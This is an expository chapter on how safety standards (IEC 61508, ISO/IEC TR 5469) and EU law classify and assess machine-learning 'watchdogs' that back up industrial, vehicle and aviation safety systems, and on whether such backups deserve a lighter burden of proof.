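Investigators are rarely called when a backup works. Suppose one watchdog faces 1,000 demands and prevents 990 accidents, while another faces 20 and prevents 10. Each leaves 10 accidents to investigate. The reports could look much the same, although the first watchdog has 99 percent coverage and the second only 50 percent.

Some investigation reports describe backups that worked. The Swiss Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen's *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680* describes two aircraft that came too close. TCAS ordered one crew to climb and the other to descend, and both obeyed. The descending aircraft crossed the other's path 14 seconds after its crew reported the manoeuvre. This case shows that TCAS can resolve a conflict cleanly, which Überlingen alone would not show, but it doesn't show how often TCAS does so.

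Reports also contain little information about how common the same weaknesses are elsewhere. The switch on Tank 912 had lacked its padlock for more than a year before the explosion, and other depots may have had similar switches that were never needed. Uber's test cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. An investigator who finds a missing padlock or a disabled brake can show how it contributed to one accident, but needs records from sites without accidents to estimate the risk it creates.

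The shortage of accident reports about learned watchdogs is not evidence that they are safe, because few have had the authority to prevent accidents or have been in service for long enough. Their failures may also be harder to reconstruct. NTSB investigators could follow the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software had recorded each classification and predicted path. If a learned watchdog recorded only a danger score, investigators could tell that the score was too low, but not why. To test possible explanations, they would need the original sensor data and the exact version of the model that was running.

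## What standards and laws require

Many safety rules began as lessons from accidents like these. Because they record expert judgement, they can change with it. *Functional Safety*, another chapter of Lundteigen's course text (2026), describes one such change. Before the 1980s, simple relays handled the logic in shutdown systems. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that anyone should trust them with safety. Software was harder to follow than relays, its faults could stay hidden for a long time, and people could easily alter it and introduce new faults. The industry spent years working out how to use it safely, and in 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, now the general standard for electronic safety systems.

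Engineers today raise much the same objections to machine learning that software once faced. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the industry made software acceptable largely by restricting how people write it, and nobody can apply those restrictions to a network that learns its behaviour from data.

### Integrity levels

Manufacturers use IEC 61508 to certify equipment. Plant owners and engineering firms use IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, to build certified parts into a shutdown system. Both standards grade each safety function by its *safety integrity level*, or SIL.

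| Level | Permitted failures, if demands come less than once a year | Permitted dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the function to the risk they can accept. The hardwired shutdown on the gas tank, which fails one time in 200, falls in the SIL 2 range. An operator who misses one alarm in ten falls just short of SIL 1.

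The level also determines how people must develop the function, because a calculated failure probability leaves out some kinds of failure, including many design mistakes. Lundteigen gives examples from the safety manual for an ABB industrial controller. Programmers may not use loops in text-based safety programs, and may use one flow-chart language only up to SIL 2. Such strict rules were meant for programs that a reviewer can read line by line.

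### Keeping protection apart from control

Under IEC 61508, engineers first define the equipment and its normal control system, then work out what could go wrong, including a failure of the control system itself. They add safety functions to reduce the risk to an acceptable level only after this analysis. This order stops them from counting one device both as the control that keeps the pressure normal and as the protection against that control's failure. Supervisors at Buncefield lost the distinction between control and protection when they began using the level alarms to decide when to stop filling.

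Some standards define separation for individual parts. The Czech site nlfnorm.cz reproduces a requirement for industrial furnaces that the sensors in a protective system must be independent of process control. The two systems may exchange information if this cannot compromise safety. Under this requirement, a learned watchdog could read the protective system's sensors, as the hydrogen design does, but it must not be able to disturb the shutdown.

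### What "not recommended" means

Part 3 of the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, covers software. Its table of design techniques lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. At SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) points out, AI is "neither recommended nor not recommended". A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended is supposed to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement. People often describe the 2010 edition as banning AI, and Lundteigen writes that it "does not permit" AI, but the table's wording is weaker and narrower than that. Even so, few developers would probably want to argue the point with an assessor.

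The row may not cover a learned watchdog. Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that it concerns AI that corrects faults inside a control system, not AI that carries out the system's intended function. The next row in the table discourages software that rearranges itself after a fault, and both techniques would make the system unpredictable just when something has gone wrong. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, favours some watchdog-like uses, describing AI as a very efficient way to support fault forecasting, maintenance and supervision.

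Braband and Schäbe read the wording correctly, but their reading does not help a learned watchdog much, because the reasons behind the entry still apply to it. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), those reasons are that AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification, has no built-in design faults, is simple enough to understand, behaves predictably and can be tested. Lundteigen explains that the first is difficult because training data replace a written specification, so an assessor has no clear statement to check the behaviour against.

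According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the standards for railways, process plants and machinery are as strict about AI as IEC 61508. The paper identifies only one safety standard that allows AI, ISO 26262 for cars, and that standard allows it only by not mentioning it. This omission may be one reason why trained networks were used in car brakes before they were used in shutdown valves.

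### A failure budget for the model

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens' railway business and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, propose fitting machine learning into the existing levels by treating a trained model's errors as random failures with a measurable rate. They would give the model part of the failure probability that the level permits. Conventional standards instead treat software errors as design faults, which good practice should make negligible.

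Suppose the electronics of a learned watchdog on the gas tank fail one time in 230. If the whole watchdog may fail on 5 demands in 100, which is within SIL 1, the model can misjudge about 4.6 percent of surges. By the rule of thumb used earlier, about 100 surges in a row without a miss would demonstrate this with 99 percent confidence. If the watchdog may fail on only 5 demands in 1,000, which is within SIL 2, the electronics account for most of the allowed failures, and the demonstration takes more than 7,000 surges. Testing a learned watchdog therefore stops being practical for most plants at roughly the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

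A manufacturer could also cite a long record of use without failures. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A thousand devices could accumulate 3 million hours in about four months, but 300 million would take them 34 years, and nobody could retrain the model in the meantime. Braband and Schäbe conclude that such records are hard to accumulate and that assessors will have to examine the model itself.

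*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing fixed lists of measures for machine learning with an *assurance case*, in which developers argue in a structured way that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular system. This suits a learned watchdog because the right measures depend heavily on what the watchdog does and what other safeguards back it up. However, an assessor can check a list much more easily than an argument.

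### Usage levels for AI

International standards bodies have since tried to replace the single row in the 2010 table with something more detailed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of a technical report called TR 5469, covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI
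- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

TR 5469, published in 2024, gives advice and contains no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how closely the AI is involved in safety. The examples in the table are illustrations. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the published text unchanged.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
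|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make automatic decisions | A network that closes the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make automatic decisions | A network that looks for faults in the system's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Only a development tool, for functions that can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automatic decisions | A program that helps engineers write the shutdown logic |
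| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An early warning that reduces how often the shutdown must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | Production planning on an isolated computer |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose numbers engineers chose and understand. For Class II, existing standards cover part of the problem, and developers can fill the gap with extra methods. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

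Level C matters most when a learned watchdog acts first and a hardwired one acts last. It includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The hydrogen forecasts fit this level because the hardwired shutdown remains in place as a backup. They would no longer fit if designers raised the shutdown's limit, assuming that the crew would already have acted on a forecast.

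A Class II model at level C still needs an appropriate set of requirements, and no such set exists for a Class III model. A model at level C must also finish learning before it goes into use. A model may continue learning during use only at level D, where the AI cannot affect safety.

For AI that controls equipment, TR 5469 describes backup controllers and command limits much like those in control theory. The monitor that triggers a backup controller may itself be AI, but its designers have to justify that it is independent enough of the system it watches. The runway watchdog would have had difficulty meeting that condition because it read values from inside the network it was checking.

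### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 is based on a description of AI that does not fit all safety-related systems. The wording he quotes divides an AI system into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce outputs such as predictions. The algorithm is much like ordinary software, so existing safety methods can often handle it.

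Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts how a machine responds to commands. After a 1989 accident in which an airliner's crew lost all normal flight controls, NASA experimented with flying a large aircraft on engine thrust alone. By Ladkin's account, a neural network translated the pilots' usual control movements into thrust commands and kept learning in flight. The network gave commands rather than predictions, and it directly affected safety. Nobody could certify it as ordinary software because it was itself AI. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address such controllers.

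The published text of TR 5469 instead separates a model's structure, which engineers can often check like other software, from its learned parameters, which hold the knowledge. A neural controller fits this description better, so part of the objection may no longer apply. But a controller that keeps learning in flight is still outside the scheme, because TR 5469 allows learning during use only at level D.

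The objection matters less for watchdogs, because many learned watchdogs produce a danger score that a few lines of ordinary code compare with a limit. This is close to the arrangement that Ladkin says TR 5469 does describe. For that arrangement, he thinks assessors need to know which queries the rest of the system will send to the model and whether the model's outputs are accurate for them. A watchdog's assessors would need to know this for rare hazards in particular, where they have the least data.

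### The next editions

A successor called TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice into requirements. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project and registered a new one for Part 1, which will contain the requirements. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. According to the scope in *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, developers will have to use TS 22440 together with existing safety standards.

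IEC is also revising IEC 61508. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the new scope clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

An earlier draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment shows the likely direction. The draft applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software if developers also meet the requirements of TS 22440. It does not list Class III software, although engineers could still use integrity levels for the hardware it runs on. If the final text keeps this approach, developers could qualify a learned watchdog for a safety function without having to justify going against a "not recommended"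 rating. They would first have to show that it belongs in Class II, which may be the hardest step for a deep network that processes camera images.

### The EU's two routes to a safety component

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to manage risks, control the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and make the systems log events automatically. Good logs would help investigators reconstruct why a learned watchdog failed, a problem described under accident investigations.

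An AI system in a product can be high-risk if it is a *safety component*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways it can qualify as one.

**Purpose.** The provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The draft counts monitoring for dangerous situations, triggering a safe stop and supervising another safety device as serving this purpose. Its examples include a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area, a gas monitor that commands a shutdown, and a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protection.

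An AI system that its provider did not intend for a safety purpose is still a safety component if its malfunction would endanger people or property. For example, a system that makes a household gas burner more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.

The second route limits how much a provider can gain by describing a safety function as a convenience. It also covers false positives, false negatives and late responses, which the draft includes among the failures that count. One of the draft's examples is lane assistance that suddenly steers a car into a collision.

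Calling a watchdog a backup therefore does not lower its legal class. A backup exists to prevent harm, which tends to make it a safety component. This legal class can differ from the engineering classification. An early-warning system at usage level C is outside the safety function under TR 5469, but its monitoring would be a safety function under the Commission's draft. Both labels can be correct because classification under TR 5469 depends on whether the plant relies on the system to keep risk acceptable, while under the Act it depends on what the provider says the system is for and what happens if it fails.

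### The further condition

A safety component is high-risk by this route only if EU product law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Some manufacturers can avoid this assessment by following harmonised standards, which the EU has officially recognised. According to the Commission's draft, doing so does not change whether the AI is high-risk. But an AI watchdog in a simple product is not high-risk under this rule if the law lets the manufacturer certify the product alone, without requiring those standards.

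A watchdog's risk class depends heavily on the product it is built into. The same person-detecting network could be high-risk in one machine and not in another, even if it missed just as many people in both. Using existing product categories makes the law easier to apply, but the class is only a rough guide to how dangerous a particular watchdog is.

For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's laws and applies only a few of its own articles directly. Automatic braking in a European car therefore does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The American braking rule, FMVSS 127, sets tests that the whole car must pass, whether or not its watchdog uses machine learning.

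The Act has a separate entry for critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used in road traffic, in digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory passage, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, which closely matches the definition of a watchdog. Components meant only for cybersecurity are excluded, but under the Commission's draft this exclusion applies only to infrastructure. A cybersecurity component in a product can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

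The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, so the final wording may differ. The Act originally required AI safety components in products to comply by August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to August 2028 at the latest.

### Watchdogs that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, always requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, which include some learned watchdogs. Machines with such components built in also need the assessment, but only for those components. Manufacturers of most other machinery listed in the regulation can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards.

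Singling out systems that keep learning makes sense because a test result describes the watchdog only as it was on the day of the test. If the watchdog later adjusts to thousands of hours of ordinary operation, it may come to classify a rare warning sign as normal, and the old results will not show the change. TR 5469 warns of the same drift away from infrequent but real conditions.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose training ended before the sale. The everyday meaning suggests it does not. But a frozen network can also have faults that its manufacturer failed to find, so an outside assessment would be useful there too. Exempting frozen networks would encourage manufacturers to freeze their models, which is sensible for safety, but it would also let a poorly trained model avoid scrutiny.

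### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear standards deal with the risk of AI mainly by excluding it. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* interprets IEC 60880, the standard for the most important software in nuclear plants, as banning AI at high integrity levels. The assessment for the US nuclear regulator, mentioned under control theory, similarly expected physics-based models in the roles that matter for safety. The drawback is that a learned monitor might notice a developing fault that a fixed limit misses. But adding one is hardest to justify in a reactor's protection system, which is already strong. The case for trying one is stronger outside that system, where it could only advise operators.

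According to the same paper, aviation standards are similarly strict about AI in critical software, and DO-178C amounts to another ban. Aviation also limits reliance on backups, whether or not they use AI. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, authorities may not count collision-avoidance equipment on board aircraft, such as TCAS, when they decide whether an area needs air traffic services. A country therefore may not employ fewer controllers because TCAS might save an aircraft after a controller's mistake.

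The aviation rule addresses the decisions people make because a backup exists, whatever technology the backup uses. It keeps the primary protection as strong as before, so the backup's benefit is additional. The same principle applies to the limit on the factory truck's scanner.

### Should a backup face a lighter burden of proof?

The argument for a lighter burden is that if a plant is acceptably safe without the learned watchdog, a miss leaves it no worse off than before, and every hazard caught is a gain. Requiring near-perfect reliability would then keep out devices that could save lives. Holding the mammography safety net to the failure rate of a shutdown valve would make little sense, since each cancer it finds is one that the radiologists might have missed. Level C of TR 5469 reflects part of this reasoning. Braband and Schäbe go further, writing that an assistance system normally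 needs no integrity level if a human can always override it.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, is more cautious. Its *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) says that developers cannot yet show that AI meets conventional good practice and will need other safety arguments to close the gap. It recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains. Its general advice makes no exception for AI that serves only as a backup.

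The main weakness in the case for a lighter burden is that it assumes adding a watchdog changes nothing else. Suppose operators deal with 90 of every 100 hazards, and the other ten lead to accidents. A learned watchdog then catches 40 of the 100 before the operators have to act. If relying on it makes operators less attentive and they miss one in five of the remaining 60, there will be 12 accidents instead of ten, even though the watchdog worked as designed. If they missed one in six, there would be ten accidents, the same as before.

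Being able to override a watchdog protects people only if they recognise the error and have time to correct it. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crash. A driver whose car brakes hard for a shadow can press the accelerator, but the car behind may hit them first.

The evidence required for a watchdog should depend on what it can do and which other safeguards people relax because of it, not on whether its maker calls it a backup. If it only issues warnings and the plant has relaxed no other safeguards, modest evidence that it detects hazards could be enough, provided that false alarms do not overwhelm the operators. A watchdog that can brake, steer or shut down equipment needs stronger evidence that its false activations are harmless, even if nobody relies on it to catch every hazard. If the plant cuts staff, tests its valves less often or widens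 a hardwired limit because of the watchdog, safety depends on it, and it should meet the same standard as any other safety function.

A regulator can enforce most of this through written requirements, as the aviation rule does, but a rule cannot stop operators from paying less attention, so that has to be measured. A plant could record how quickly and how often its operators respond to the existing hardwired alarms, run the learned watchdog silently for a few months, and then check whether those responses change after the watchdog's warnings are switched on.
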